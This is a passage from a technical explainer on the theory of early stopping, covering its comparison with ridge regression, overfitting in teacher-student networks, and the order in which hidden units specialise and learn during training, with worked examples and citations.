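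In the example, the strong weight was learned first only because it lay along the wide direction. If the two weights are swapped, w² is 0.01 along the wide direction and 1 along the narrow one, so nearly all of the target lies along the narrow direction. The wide direction still gets halfway at t = 0.7 and the narrow one at t = 14. Stopping at t = 4.6 now leaves a total error of 0.65, three times the error after complete training. The best stopping time is about 36, with an error of 0.18.

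The strength of the target affects when to stop, through the logarithm in t*, but not how fast the model learns. Early stopping on a linear model therefore works best when the target lies mainly along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Learning speed can depend on the target's strength only in a model with at least two layers of weights.

### Ridge regression with a penalty of 1/t

Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on the squared size of the weights. It minimises (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − b·xᵢ)² + λ|b|², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Along each direction, its solution also falls short of b̂, reaching a fraction L/(L + λ) of b̂'s value. With λ = 1/t, the two methods compare as follows.

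| L × t | Fraction reached by stopping at t | Fraction reached by ridge with λ = 1/t |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 83.3% |
| 20 | 100.0% | 95.2% |

The two methods nearly agree along the narrow directions, where little learning has happened. Along the wide ones, gradient descent has almost fully learned the weights, while ridge regression still shrinks them. Ali and colleagues also show that stopped gradient descent is exactly equivalent to ridge regression with a separate penalty for each direction, equal to L/(exp(Lt) − 1). In the example at t = 4.6, the penalty is 0.19 for the narrow direction, close to 1/t, but only 0.01 for the wide one.

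Their main theorem shows that, at λ = 1/t, early stopping's expected squared error in the weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, for every time t, every set of inputs and every true rule. In the proof, x stands for Lt. The share of the true weight still missing is exp(−x) for gradient descent and 1/(1 + x) for ridge, which is never smaller. The share of noise absorbed is 1 − exp(−x) for gradient descent and x/(1 + x) for ridge, a ratio of at most 1.2985. The error from noise is proportional to the square of this share, so for gradient descent it is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times that for ridge. The bound holds along each direction, so it also holds for the sum.

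For errors on new inputs, the bound has been proved only on average over true rules with no preferred direction. In that setting, a well-tuned ridge penalty is the best possible choice, and well-timed early stopping has at most 1.22 times its error. The gap was much smaller in a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, where the lowest errors of the two methods differed by 0.4%.

The two methods can differ more when the true rule has preferred directions. In the example with the strong weight along the wide direction, the best single penalty is about 0.125 and gives a total error of 0.042, nearly twice that of the best stopping time. A penalty large enough to keep the noise out of the narrow direction also removes 11% of the strong weight, while stopping at t = 3.3 removes less than 4%. When the targets are swapped, both methods give a total error of about 0.18.

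### When stopping beats ridge regression

Statisticians have studied for longer how quickly the error falls as the number of examples grows. Much of their work concerns kernel methods, which are linear models on a fixed, often infinite, list of features computed from the inputs. The formulas above apply to kernel methods direction by direction, and they also describe very wide neural networks whose hidden units barely change during training.

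In *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto (2007) chose the stopping time for linear models by balancing bias against variance, and proved upper bounds on the resulting error. A draft by Yao and colleagues gives a convergence rate of m^(−1/2) for m examples in some cases. This is minimax optimal, meaning that no method can guarantee a faster rate for every problem in the class. The draft also reports better rates than ridge regression where ridge fails, but it compares upper bounds, and the one for ridge may be too pessimistic.

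Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, gave a rule that computes the stopping time from the training inputs and the noise level, without held-out data. Their analysis measures training time t as the running sum of the step sizes. Up to the stopping time, the error at the training inputs is at most about 1.5/t with high probability. In their example, which uses 100 noisy points on a V-shaped curve, the error reached its minimum within about 20 steps and then rose. Their rule reaches the minimax rate for several kinds of kernel. The kernel in their example allows functions with kinks like the one in the V, and its ith eigenvalue falls like 1/i². This gives a rate of n^(−2/3) for n training examples, so eight times as many examples cut the error to a quarter.

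*Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows that for any ridge penalty, there is a stopping time at which the error of gradient descent on new inputs is at most a constant times that of ridge regression. The result assumes that the true rule is linear, that the signal is not too strong compared with the noise, and that the inputs are well behaved (independent coordinates without extreme values, after a change of axes). It extends the 1.69 result to rules with preferred directions, though the constant may be larger. No such bound holds in reverse, because on some problems the ratio of ridge's error to that of gradient descent keeps growing with the amount of data, even with the best ridge penalty.

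Early stopping can beat ridge regression when the true rule is strongly concentrated along the wide directions, those in which the inputs vary most. Suppose the eigenvalues of the input covariance fall like i^(−a), and let r measure how strongly the rule is concentrated along these directions. As the number of training examples n grows, the error of gradient descent with early stopping falls at the best possible rate, n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)), for every r. Ridge regression matches this rate up to r = 1, but beyond that it cannot do better than n^(−2a/(1+2a)) on some problems, a limit statisticians call saturation. For a = 2 and r = 2, the rates are n^(−8/9) for early stopping and n^(−4/5) for ridge. Ridge falls behind because it leaves a fraction of about λ/L of the weight unlearned along a wide direction with eigenvalue L, where λ is the ridge penalty. Gradient descent leaves a fraction exp(−Lt)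 after training time t, which soon becomes negligible.

Wu and colleagues allow only penalties of zero or more, although a slightly negative penalty is best on some problems. They also ignore constant factors, which can matter more than rates for any particular dataset. Cheng (2026), in *Dimension-free spectral laws and the risk of spectral filters*, gives sharper formulas for the error itself. These formulas cover gradient descent, ridge regression and related methods together, since all of them are rules for how much of each direction to keep.

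Wu and colleagues also found that gradient descent can do worse than a simpler form of online training that goes through the examples once. In their construction with n examples, a single direction with variance n^(−0.9) contains the whole target, and at least n² other directions share a total variance of about 1. With so many other directions, each example has a combination of them that barely overlaps with any other example's, and gradient descent can use it to memorise the label. With 10,000 examples, gradient descent learns the useful direction only about 2.5 times as fast as it memorises, so memorisation accounts for more than a quarter of the fit. Wherever training stops, the error falls no faster than n^(−0.2). Online training gains nothing from memorising because it never sees an example twice, and its error falls almost as fast as 1/n. They prove that gradient descent is never much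 worse than online training when the eigenvalues fall quickly and without such a long, flat tail.

### Classification

Logistic regression, the linear model for yes-or-no labels, turns b·x into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−b·x)). Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. If the model has at least as many weights as there are examples, some set of weights will usually fit every training label, including the wrong ones. Multiplying those weights by any number above 1 makes every prediction more confident and lowers the training loss. Under gradient descent, the weights therefore grow without limit, while their direction approaches the one that separates the two classes by the widest margin.

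This overconfidence raises the loss. Suppose the true probability of "yes" for some input is 0.7 and the model predicts 0.7, which gives an average loss of 0.61. If all the weights then grow tenfold, the predicted probability rises to 0.9998. The model still predicts "yes", so it makes no more mistakes than before, but its average loss is now 2.5.

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies models with more weights than examples, trained on noisy labels. If training runs to completion, the loss on new data is unbounded and the predicted probabilities stay wrong, however many examples there are. With a suitable stopping time, both the loss and the probabilities approach the best possible values as the number of examples grows. The gap can also be large when only wrong answers are counted. For a broad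 class of problems, early stopping needs a number of examples that grows polynomially with the desired accuracy, whereas any method that fits all the training labels needs exponentially many.

In *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026) give explicit rates for two overlapping clouds of points, some of whose labels have been flipped. If the variance along the i-th direction falls like 1/i², the excess error of stopped gradient descent falls like n^(−2/3), and no classifier can do better. For classifiers that fit every training label, it can fall no faster than 1/ln(n) when the number of weights grows like n ln(n). Ignoring constants, reaching an excess error of 5% takes about 90 examples with early stopping and nearly 500 million when the classifier fits every label.

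Both papers rely on oracle stopping, which uses information unavailable in practice. Buna and colleagues stop when the weights reach four times the length of the best classifier's weights, a length that is unknown in practice. In their simulations with 972 examples, 3,888 weights and a tenth of the labels flipped, the error fell and then rose, as their theory predicts.

The link with ridge regression holds only loosely here. Wu and colleagues compare the weights that gradient descent passes through with those given by a squared penalty of matching strength. For any smooth convex loss (one without separate valleys), the two differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415, and in direction by at most 45 degrees. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025) again use a penalty of 1/t in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*. They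 prove that the stopped model's loss plus a quarter of that penalty lies between the minimum of the ridge-penalised loss with a quarter of the penalty and its minimum with the full penalty. The training error of a neural network is not convex, so neither result applies to it.

### Why the worst size is in the middle

Narrow directions cause the overfitting, so it matters how many of them a dataset has. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, worked this out for a linear teacher with N weights, a linear student of the same size, and P noisy examples. They draw inputs from a distribution that varies equally in all directions, but a finite sample still varies more in some directions than in others. Random matrix theory predicts the size of this variation. In their units, the non-zero eigenvalues lie between (√(P/N) − 1)² and (√(P/N)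 + 1)².

With twice as many examples as weights, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.17, so there are no directions along which the examples barely vary. With half as many examples as weights, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue is about 0.09. Half of the eigenvalues are exactly zero, so the examples don't vary along those directions and the weights there never move. The student never learns that part of the rule, which reduces accuracy, but it also fits no noise there. With equal numbers of examples and weights, eigenvalues come arbitrarily close to zero. The student eventually learns these directions, which are the noisiest. Overtraining, the rise in error after the best stopping time, is therefore worst when the number of weights equals the number of examples, and it can be avoided by making the model either smaller or larger.

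At every ratio they examined, early stopping had an error within 3% of that of the best ridge penalty, which no method can beat in this set-up. The small gap arises because the eigenvalues are spread out, so different directions have different best stopping times, and it is largest when P = N. The best stopping time grows roughly with the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, as the formula for a single direction suggests.

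Stopping early leaves the weights close to where they started, so it works only if they start small. When there are fewer examples than weights, training can't fully correct large starting weights, because it never changes them along directions that the examples don't cover.

Advani and Saxe then asked whether networks with rectifiers behave the same way. Their teacher network had 15 inputs and 30 hidden units, and labelled 300 examples with as much noise as signal. They first trained only the student's output weights and kept its hidden weights fixed at random values, so the student was a linear model on fixed features. Overtraining was worst at about 300 hidden units, where the number of trainable weights equals the number of examples. With the best stopping time, the largest student they tried, with 16,326 hidden units, predicted best, but without early stopping the best student had only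 about 60.

Then they trained both layers. The peak moved to roughly 19 units, where the student again had as many weights as there were examples. Without early stopping, the best size was about 5 units, well below the teacher's 30. When training stopped at the best moment, even a student with 34,430 hidden units, 115 times the number of examples, did well. This agrees with Caruana and colleagues' finding that excess size does little harm if training stops in time. The linear theory explains why for students whose hidden units stay fixed during training. Once there are more units than examples, extra units add only directions in which training never changes the weights, and they push the smallest non-zero eigenvalues further from zero.

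The theory only roughly describes student networks with both layers trained. At the worst size, their error levelled off at a high value, whereas the linear model's error grows without limit. In a test on 1,024 handwritten sevens and nines, the largest networks again did best, but Advani and Saxe trained them for only 5,000 epochs, too few to show the peak clearly. They also used the test error to choose every stopping time. Early stopping mattered much less when the labels were nearly clean. With ten times as much signal as noise and fixed hidden units, the largest students predicted best even without early stopping.

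## How hidden units specialise during training

The linear theory described Advani and Saxe's student networks only roughly when both layers were training. The hidden units then change too, and the gradient on each one depends on the state of all the others. Specialisation, in which student units come to match individual teacher units, tends to happen late and fairly suddenly, after a long period in which the error barely changes. A network stopped during that period computes a noticeably simpler function than one stopped after it.

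### Reducing a network to a few numbers

Saad and Solla's 1995 paper *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* analyses how hidden units specialise when a student network learns from a teacher network, each with one hidden layer. All output weights are fixed at 1, so training changes only the weights into the student's hidden units. The units use the S-shaped function g(z) = erf(z/√2), which rises from −1 to 1. The labels contain no noise, and training is online, with a new random input at each step.

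A student with two hidden units and 1,000 inputs has 2,000 weights, but seven numbers are enough to follow its progress. Student unit i responds to wᵢ·x and teacher unit n to uₙ·x. With many independent inputs, these responses follow a joint normal distribution, which depends only on the inner products of the weight vectors:

Rᵢₙ = wᵢ·uₙ and Qᵢₖ = wᵢ·wₖ

With two student units and two teacher units, there are four values of R and three of Q. The inner products among the teacher units never change, so the overlaps, or normalised inner products, can be calculated from these seven values. Saad and Solla derived differential equations for R and Q that contain no individual weights. Time t in these equations is the number of examples divided by the number of inputs.

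The equations are exact only for infinitely many inputs. In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) proved that, for smooth, bounded activation functions, the gap between an actual training run and the equations' predictions shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of inputs. In their simulations with 784 inputs, a single run already followed the predicted curve closely.

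### Two student units and two teacher units

The teacher units, A and B, have weight vectors of length 1 at right angles, and the student's two weight vectors start very small and random. The table shows student unit 1. Student unit 2 does the same with A and B exchanged. Each error is half the mean squared difference between the two networks' outputs, calculated with Saad and Solla's formula. The overlaps in the third and fourth rows are illustrative.

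| Stage | Overlap with A | Overlap with B | Overlap with student unit 2 | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.33 |
| Plateau | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.0116 |
| Symmetry breaks | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.0104 |
| Specialisation | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.0072 |
| Match | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

At the start, each student unit resembles teacher units A and B equally, and the gradient pulls it equally towards both. Both student units therefore settle in the same direction, halfway between A and B at 45 degrees to each, with a length of 0.58. By then, the error has fallen by 96.5%.

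Progress now stops because the gradient is zero in this symmetric state. A perfectly symmetric student would stay there forever, but random starting weights always leave small differences. Suppose student unit 1 moves a small distance r towards A and the same distance away from B, while unit 2 does the opposite. Expanding the error formula shows that the error falls by about 0.13r². With r = 0.01 the drop is 0.000013, roughly a thousandth of the error on the plateau and too small to see on a plot. But the gradient now makes r grow at a rate proportional to r.

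By Saad and Solla's formula, r grows exponentially, increasing 2.7-fold each time t increases by 15.2/η, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, growing from 0.001 to 0.1 takes about 700 examples per input. Saad and Solla drew their starting differences from between 0 and 10⁻¹², and growing from 10⁻¹² to 0.1 takes about 3,850 examples per input. The length of the plateau is therefore inversely proportional to the learning rate but depends only logarithmically on the starting differences. The random starting values also determine which student unit comes to match which teacher unit.

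Saad and Solla found the same stages when the student and teacher each had three hidden units. The student's units first became nearly identical, while the error stayed on a plateau with a predicted value of 0.0203 for small learning rates, and then separated. Larger learning rates shortened the plateau but raised its error slightly, because the student's weight vectors picked up random components unrelated to any teacher unit. When the student had fewer units than the teacher, its units still specialised, but the error levelled off above zero, at a value proportional to the number of missing units.

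Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Generalisation dynamics of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks*, attribute specialisation to terms in the equations that are quadratic in the learning rate. Those terms can't be necessary, because Saad and Solla dropped them and still found that the symmetric state is unstable. Label noise, however, enters the equations only through these terms. In the 2019 paper's simulations, runs with different amounts of noise were hard to tell apart until they left the plateau.

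### Students with more units than the teacher

Goldt and colleagues' second paper of 2019, on stochastic gradient descent, extended the analysis to noisy labels, trainable output weights and students with more units than the teacher. Its main example of the plateau has four teacher units and four student units. Midway through the plateau, all sixteen overlaps between student and teacher units are about equal. Afterwards, each student unit matches one teacher unit and the error drops sharply.

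With output weights fixed and S-shaped units, surplus student units had nothing to match. For M teacher units, L surplus student units, noise variance σ² and a small learning rate, the final error is

σ²η/(2π) × (L + M/√3)

A surplus unit adds about 1.7 times as much error as a matched one. Its target is a teacher unit with zero weights, so it can learn only noise. With two teacher units, increasing the number of student units from two to five multiplies the final error by 3.6.

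Training the output weights as well reversed this. In one run with two teacher units and five student units, two student units came to match the first teacher unit and the other three the second. The output weights within each group added up to roughly the output weight of the teacher unit it matched. Each group in effect averaged several noisy estimates of the same unit, and the final error fell as the student grew. This fits Caruana and colleagues' observation that excess size does little harm, though here the benefit depends on the units specialising. Networks with rectifiers or linear units did not specialise in this way, and their final error stayed about the same at every size.

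All these results assume online training. Goldt and colleagues also trained students on finite training sets, reusing the examples. The teacher had four units and 784 inputs, and the sets had either 4 or 50 examples per input (3,136 or 39,200). They recorded the final error and the lowest error during training, which corresponds to oracle stopping. Students with S-shaped units overtrained clearly, while those with rectifiers overtrained very little or not at all. Early stopping did not change which student size was best. With the larger training set, the best student matched the teacher's size, and with the smaller one, it had more units than the teacher. The label noise in these runs had a standard deviation of only 0.01, so they are weak evidence about data with many wrong labels.

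The theory also assumes unstructured inputs, whereas photographs are highly structured. Goldt and colleagues therefore replaced the random inputs with MNIST images of handwritten digits, still labelled by a teacher network, and the final errors agreed well with those for random inputs. They compared only final errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether the students spent time on a plateau.

Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, went further and built structured inputs from a small number of hidden coordinates, which alone determined the labels. They chose this design because real images appear to occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. Estimates are about 14 dimensions for MNIST, with 784 pixels, and 35 for CIFAR-10, with 3,072 pixel values. Student units specialised on these structured data as well.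 As in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, the networks learned functions of increasing complexity, both on the structured data and on real images, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. Real images, though, have no known teacher whose units can be compared with the student's.

### Wide networks

The small example has seven overlaps, but there are almost a million when teacher and student each have 800 hidden units. In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) therefore track the distribution of the overlaps instead of each one separately. Teacher and student both have k hidden units, and k grows in proportion to the number of inputs d. The output weights are fixed and equal, the labels are noiseless and training is online.

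The analysis splits the activation function into a sum of Hermite polynomials: a constant, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. For standard normal inputs these are uncorrelated, so each contributes a separate part of the error. The student learns the parts in this order:

1. The linear part, after a number of steps proportional to d/η. The sum of the student's weight vectors comes to equal the sum of the teacher's.
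2. The quadratic part, after about d²/η steps. This fixes the student's weights only up to a rotation, so each student unit is still a mixture of many teacher units. Its overlap with any one of them is about 1/√d, or 0.05 for 400 inputs.
3. The higher parts, which the student can learn only if individual units specialise. The matched overlaps then move towards 1 in a final refinement phase.

The tanh function has no quadratic part, so it skips the second stage. The student units on this plateau are different mixtures that together reproduce the teacher's linear and quadratic parts, whereas in the small example they were identical.

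Specialisation begins with the largest overlaps. Let r be the lowest degree above 2 that appears in the activation function, which is 3 for tanh and 4 for the rectifier. An overlap of size ω grows at a speed proportional to ηωʳ⁻¹/(kd), so small overlaps grow extremely slowly and nearly all the waiting happens at the beginning. Each student unit has k teacher units to choose from, and its largest overlap by chance is about √(log k / k). Starting from there, the time to specialise at a fixed learning rate is proportional to

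k^(1 + r/2) / (log k)^((r − 2)/2)

The randomness of single training examples also pulls overlaps back towards zero. To stop this from cancelling the growth, the learning rate must shrink as the network widens, and the estimate becomes

k^r / (log k)^(r − 2)

Since d is proportional to k and each step uses one new example, this is also the number of examples required. For rectifiers, widening the network from 280 to 560 units multiplies the time by 7 under the first formula and by about 13 under the second.

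In simulations with up to 560 units and a learning rate held at 0.1, specialisation times followed the first, faster formula. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to "quadratic shielding". Once the student has learned the linear and quadratic parts, the gradient quickly corrects any random step that would spoil them, which removes much of the noise that would otherwise hold the overlaps back. They estimate that this allows a learning rate about 75 times larger for rectifiers. Shielding changes the constant in the second formula but not the power of k, so that formula may still take over in much wider networks. The derivation assumes that the weights stay exactly where the linear and quadratic parts are correct. Measurements of how far the overlaps drift on the plateau support this as an approximation.

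Little error remains on the plateau. For rectifiers with k = d, Zhou and colleagues' formula implies that the parts of the teacher's outputs above degree 2 account for about 2.7% of their variance. The mean squared error on the plateau is twice that, because the student's own parts above degree 2 are also wrong. A student can spend most of its training time removing the last 5% of the error.

### When units do not specialise

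With some activation functions, a student network can match its teacher without its hidden units specialising. A sum of linear units is itself one linear unit, so the student cannot identify the teacher's individual units from the data. Functions with only linear and quadratic parts behave similarly in Zhou and colleagues' set-up, where the student reaches zero error while its weights are still a rotated version of the teacher's.

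Goldt and colleagues found that S-shaped student units matched teacher units one to one, whereas rectifier units each kept some overlap with several teacher units. In the wide networks, rectifier units did specialise, but some ended up pointing in exactly the opposite direction to their teacher unit. A rectifier is the sum of a linear part and an absolute value, max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2. By the time the units specialise, the student has learned the linear part, and the absolute value is the same for z and −z, so the gradient doesn't push the unit towards either sign. With the output weights fixed, a student with reversed units can't match the teacher perfectly and remains stuck at a worse solution.

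Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* that the starting weights affect specialisation more than the activation function does. By choosing those weights carefully, they trained a rectifier network that specialised and a network with an S-shaped activation function that did not, the reverse of what Goldt and colleagues had found.

One explanation uses a linear network with one output and two hidden units that learn to fit the same data. A unit with outgoing weight h and incoming weight vector w learns at a rate set by √(4s² + λ²), where s is the strength of the relation between inputs and labels. The term λ = h² − |w|² is the imbalance between the unit's two layers, which training never changes. With s = 1, a balanced unit has a rate of 2 and one with λ = 3 has a rate of about 3.6. If one unit's imbalance is large enough, it finishes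 learning before the other has begun, leaving the slower unit nothing to learn.

Jarvis and colleagues then trained nonlinear students with two units on a teacher with one. For both activation functions, specialisation depended most on how unequal the two output weights were at the start. They measured specialisation by how much of the student's computation a few units perform, so a student in which several units share a teacher unit counts as unspecialised. Goldt and colleagues' averaging students, which had the lowest errors, would score low on this measure. The two studies are compatible if the activation function determines the outcome when training starts from ordinary small random weights, and deliberately unequal starting weights can override its effect.

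Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen hidden units at each training step, can prevent specialisation altogether. Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, studied students and teachers of equal size at small learning rates. They found that when the probability of keeping a unit on is below a critical value, the symmetric state becomes stable. Small differences between the units then die out, and the student stays on the plateau however long training lasts.

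Staying unspecialised can sometimes give a lower error. Mori and Mignacco also trained two student units on one teacher unit with noisy labels. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, its variance was three times that of the teacher's output. At that noise level, dropout that kept units on 70% of the time produced an unspecialised student with a lower error than the specialised student produced by keeping them on 96% of the time. With little noise, little or no dropout was best. At an intermediate noise level, more dropout was better if training ended before specialisation, and less was better if it continued past it.

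When training reuses a fixed set of examples, the size of that set can also determine whether hidden units specialise. Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, calculated the state a student network reaches after unlimited training, in a limit where training is very noisy. Below a critical number of examples, the units do not specialise. As the training set grows past this number, specialisation develops gradually in networks with two hidden units and appears abruptly in those with three or more.

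### Stopping on the plateau

A student stopped on the plateau has learned an averaged version of the teacher. In the example where each network has two hidden units, both student units compute g(0.408 × (u₁·x + u₂·x)), where u₁ and u₂ are the weight vectors of teacher units A and B. The student's output therefore depends only on the sum of the two teacher units' inputs. If both inputs are 1, the teacher's output is 1.37, and if one is 2 and the other is 0, it is 0.95. The student's output is 1.17 in both cases, close to the average of the two correct answers.

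This is a good approximation for most inputs, so only 3.5% of the original error remains. With fresh, noiseless examples, further training can only help, but with a limited set of noisy examples, the student may fit noise before its units separate.

The error curve is a poor guide to when the hidden units will specialise. It stays almost flat on the plateau while the differences between the units grow from a millionth to a hundredth. Someone who stops training when the validation error no longer falls could therefore easily stop just before the units specialise.

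A single long plateau occurs partly because all the teacher units are equally strong. Saad and Solla report that when the teacher units differ in importance, student units leave the symmetric state one after another, starting with those that match the most important teacher units, so training might stop at any of several points with only part of the teacher learned.

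## Why strong teacher units are learned before weak ones

Student units match the most important teacher units first. The reason is easiest to see in a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function between them, because its training equations can be solved exactly.

### Two layers of weights

Take one input x, one hidden unit and one output. The hidden unit multiplies x by a weight a, and the output multiplies the result by a weight b, so the network computes abx. Suppose the correct rule is y = sx, where s is its strength, and the input has a variance of 1. Half the mean squared error is then (s − ab)²/2, and under gradient descent with very small steps the weights obey

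da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Both equations contain the remaining gap, s − ab, but each multiplies it by the weight in the other layer. If b is nearly zero, changing a hardly affects the output, so the gradient on a is nearly zero too. The product u = ab is the network's overall weight. If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

While u is small, the gap s − u is almost s, so u grows exponentially at a rate of 2s in the two-layer network. Going from u₀ to half strength takes ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). A one-layer network instead obeys du/dt = s − u, so it closes half the gap in 0.69 time units whatever the strength. In the table, the two-layer network starts at u₀ = 0.001 and the one-layer network starts at zero.

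| Strength s | Time to half strength, two layers | Time to half strength, one layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 23.0 | 0.69 |

A tenfold drop in strength lengthens the wait about sevenfold. The factor is less than ten because a weak weight does not have to grow as far. Smaller starting weights also lengthen the wait, but they do not lengthen the rise that follows. With s = 1, going from 10% to 90% of full strength takes 2.2 time units from any small starting weight, while the time to half strength increases from 3.45 to 6.9 when u₀ falls from a thousandth to a millionth. So learning looks more like a sudden step when the initial weights are smaller.

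*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solved these equations and showed when a larger linear network behaves like many copies of this tiny one. A singular value decomposition splits the correlations between the larger network's inputs and outputs into components, each of which links one pattern across the inputs to one pattern across the outputs and has its own strength. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variances, and the starting weights are small and suitably arranged, each component follows the equation for u independently of the others.

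Random starting weights are not arranged in this way, so the components compete at first. In simulations, this competition delayed learning somewhat, but the exact curves were still a good approximation. A tanh network trained on 32 items with 1,000 features each also followed the curves fairly closely, though Saxe and colleagues expected this to depend on the problem.

A linear network with N hidden units can represent at most N components, and by the end of training it has learned the N strongest. A larger network computes nearly the same function partway through training, after it has learned the Nth component and before it learns the next. Caruana and colleagues claim that large networks pass through the models that small ones learn. For linear networks this is close to exact, provided the strengths of the components are well separated.

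### What a half-trained network gets wrong

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) returned to the model as a theory of how children learn categories. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, they trained linear networks to predict the properties of living things. A small example modelled on theirs has four items, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Both animals can move, both plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

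The components that describe animals or plants as a group have strength √3 (about 1.73) because two items share a property. Those that distinguish the canary from the salmon, or the oak from the rose, have strength 1. Starting from u₀ = 0.001, the network reaches half the strength of the group components at t = 2.2 and of the finer ones at t = 3.5. Between these times, it has mostly learned what animals have in common and little about how they differ. At t = 2.8, its score for "the salmon can fly" is about 0.35, compared with 0.56 for the canary. The salmon's score then falls to zero and the canary's rises to one.

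Stopping training at t = 2.8 would give a network that separates animals from plants well but canaries from salmon badly. A one-layer network never makes this mistake, because it learns all the components at the same pace and its score for whether a salmon can fly stays at zero.

### When strength does not set the order

The order depends on small, balanced starting weights. Jarvis and colleagues give a hidden unit's learning rate as √(4s² + λ²), where s is the strength of the teacher unit and λ is the imbalance between the network's two layers. With λ = 0, teacher units of strengths 10 and 1 are learned at rates of 20 and 2. With λ = 20, the rates are 28.3 and 20.1, so the network learns both units at similar speeds. One layer is then already large, and the network learns almost as if it had only the other.

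Unequal input variances can also change the order. If the input has variance L, the growth equation becomes du/dt = 2Lu(s − u), so the speed depends on both the variance and the strength s. In the linear model with the swapped target, one layer of weights got halfway to the weak weight (0.1, with L = 1) at t = 0.7 and halfway to the strong one (1, with L = 0.05) at t = 14. If each direction has its own hidden unit and output, and u starts at 0.001, the times are 23 and 69. The network still learns the weak weight first, but the second layer reduces the ratio of the two times from 20 to 3.

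### Components too weak to find

Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, applied the same equations to noisy labels. They used a linear teacher with 100 inputs, 50 outputs and one or three components to label 100 examples. They then added noise to the labels, which introduced further components with strengths up to 1.71. The linear student had 50 hidden units, far more than it needed.

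The student learns the components of its training data from strongest to weakest, so its error on new inputs fell in steps, one for each sufficiently strong teacher component. The error then levelled off, and rose once the student began to learn components that came from noise. The lowest error depended on the teacher's strengths and hardly at all on the student's size, because extra hidden units mostly add noise components that the student would learn after the best stopping time. Students with five layers reached the same lowest error, although random starting weights delayed their learning more. Networks with leaky rectifiers, which shrink negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, showed the same steps and the same late rise in error, but started to overfit earlier than the linear networks, especially when deep.

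A teacher component can also be too weak to learn from the data. With 100 inputs and 50 outputs, if its strength is below 0.84, the matching component of the training data is unrelated to it. By Lampinen and Ganguli's formulas, learning a single teacher component of strength 3 can remove at most 84% of the error, and learning one of strength 1 at most 8%. Stopping before the student learns such a weak component therefore adds little error, even though the component is a real part of the teacher.

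Early stopping is not the best method here. Noise raises the strength of one component from 3 to 3.25 in the training data, but the best value for the student to learn is 2.75. By the time the student has learned the weaker components, it has overshot this value on the strong one. Lampinen and Ganguli give a procedure without gradient descent that shrinks each strong component of the data to its own best value and deletes the rest. They prove that it does at least as well as gradient descent stopped at the ideal moment.

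### The gradient on a rectifier unit

In a linear network, any mixture of hidden units that spans the right patterns works equally well, so there are strong components but no strong units. Tian studied networks with rectifiers, where individual units matter. The teacher and the student compute

f*(x) = Σⱼ v*ⱼ σ(w*ⱼ·x) and f(x) = Σₖ vₖ σ(wₖ·x)

Each hidden unit also has a constant, omitted from the formulas. The student has at least as many units as the teacher. A network may have several outputs, so the outgoing weights v*ⱼ and vₖ are vectors. The teacher's incoming weight vectors have length one, so the length of v*ⱼ is the strength of teacher unit j.

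Training never compares a student unit with a teacher unit directly, but the gradient carries the comparison back from the output. If student unit k is inactive for an input x, its gradient signal is zero. If it is active, the signal is

gₖ(x) = Σⱼ αₖⱼ f*ⱼ(x) − Σᵢ βₖᵢ fᵢ(x)

where f*ⱼ(x) and fᵢ(x) are the outputs of teacher unit j and student unit i. The coefficient αₖⱼ = vₖ·v*ⱼ is the inner product of the student unit's outgoing weights with the teacher unit's, and βₖᵢ = vₖ·vᵢ is the same for two student units. Gradient descent moves wₖ in the direction of gₖ(x)x, averaged over the examples.

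As in the linear network, the signal that trains one layer contains the weights of the other. With a single output, αₖⱼ is the student unit's outgoing weight times the teacher unit's strength. Early in training the student's outputs are small, so the first sum dominates. For any active student unit, αₖⱼ is ten times as large for a teacher unit of strength 1 as for one of strength 0.1. This suggests that the student learns strong units first, but doesn't prove it, because the training signal also depends on the inputs and on how the student units interact.

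### Matching at zero gradient

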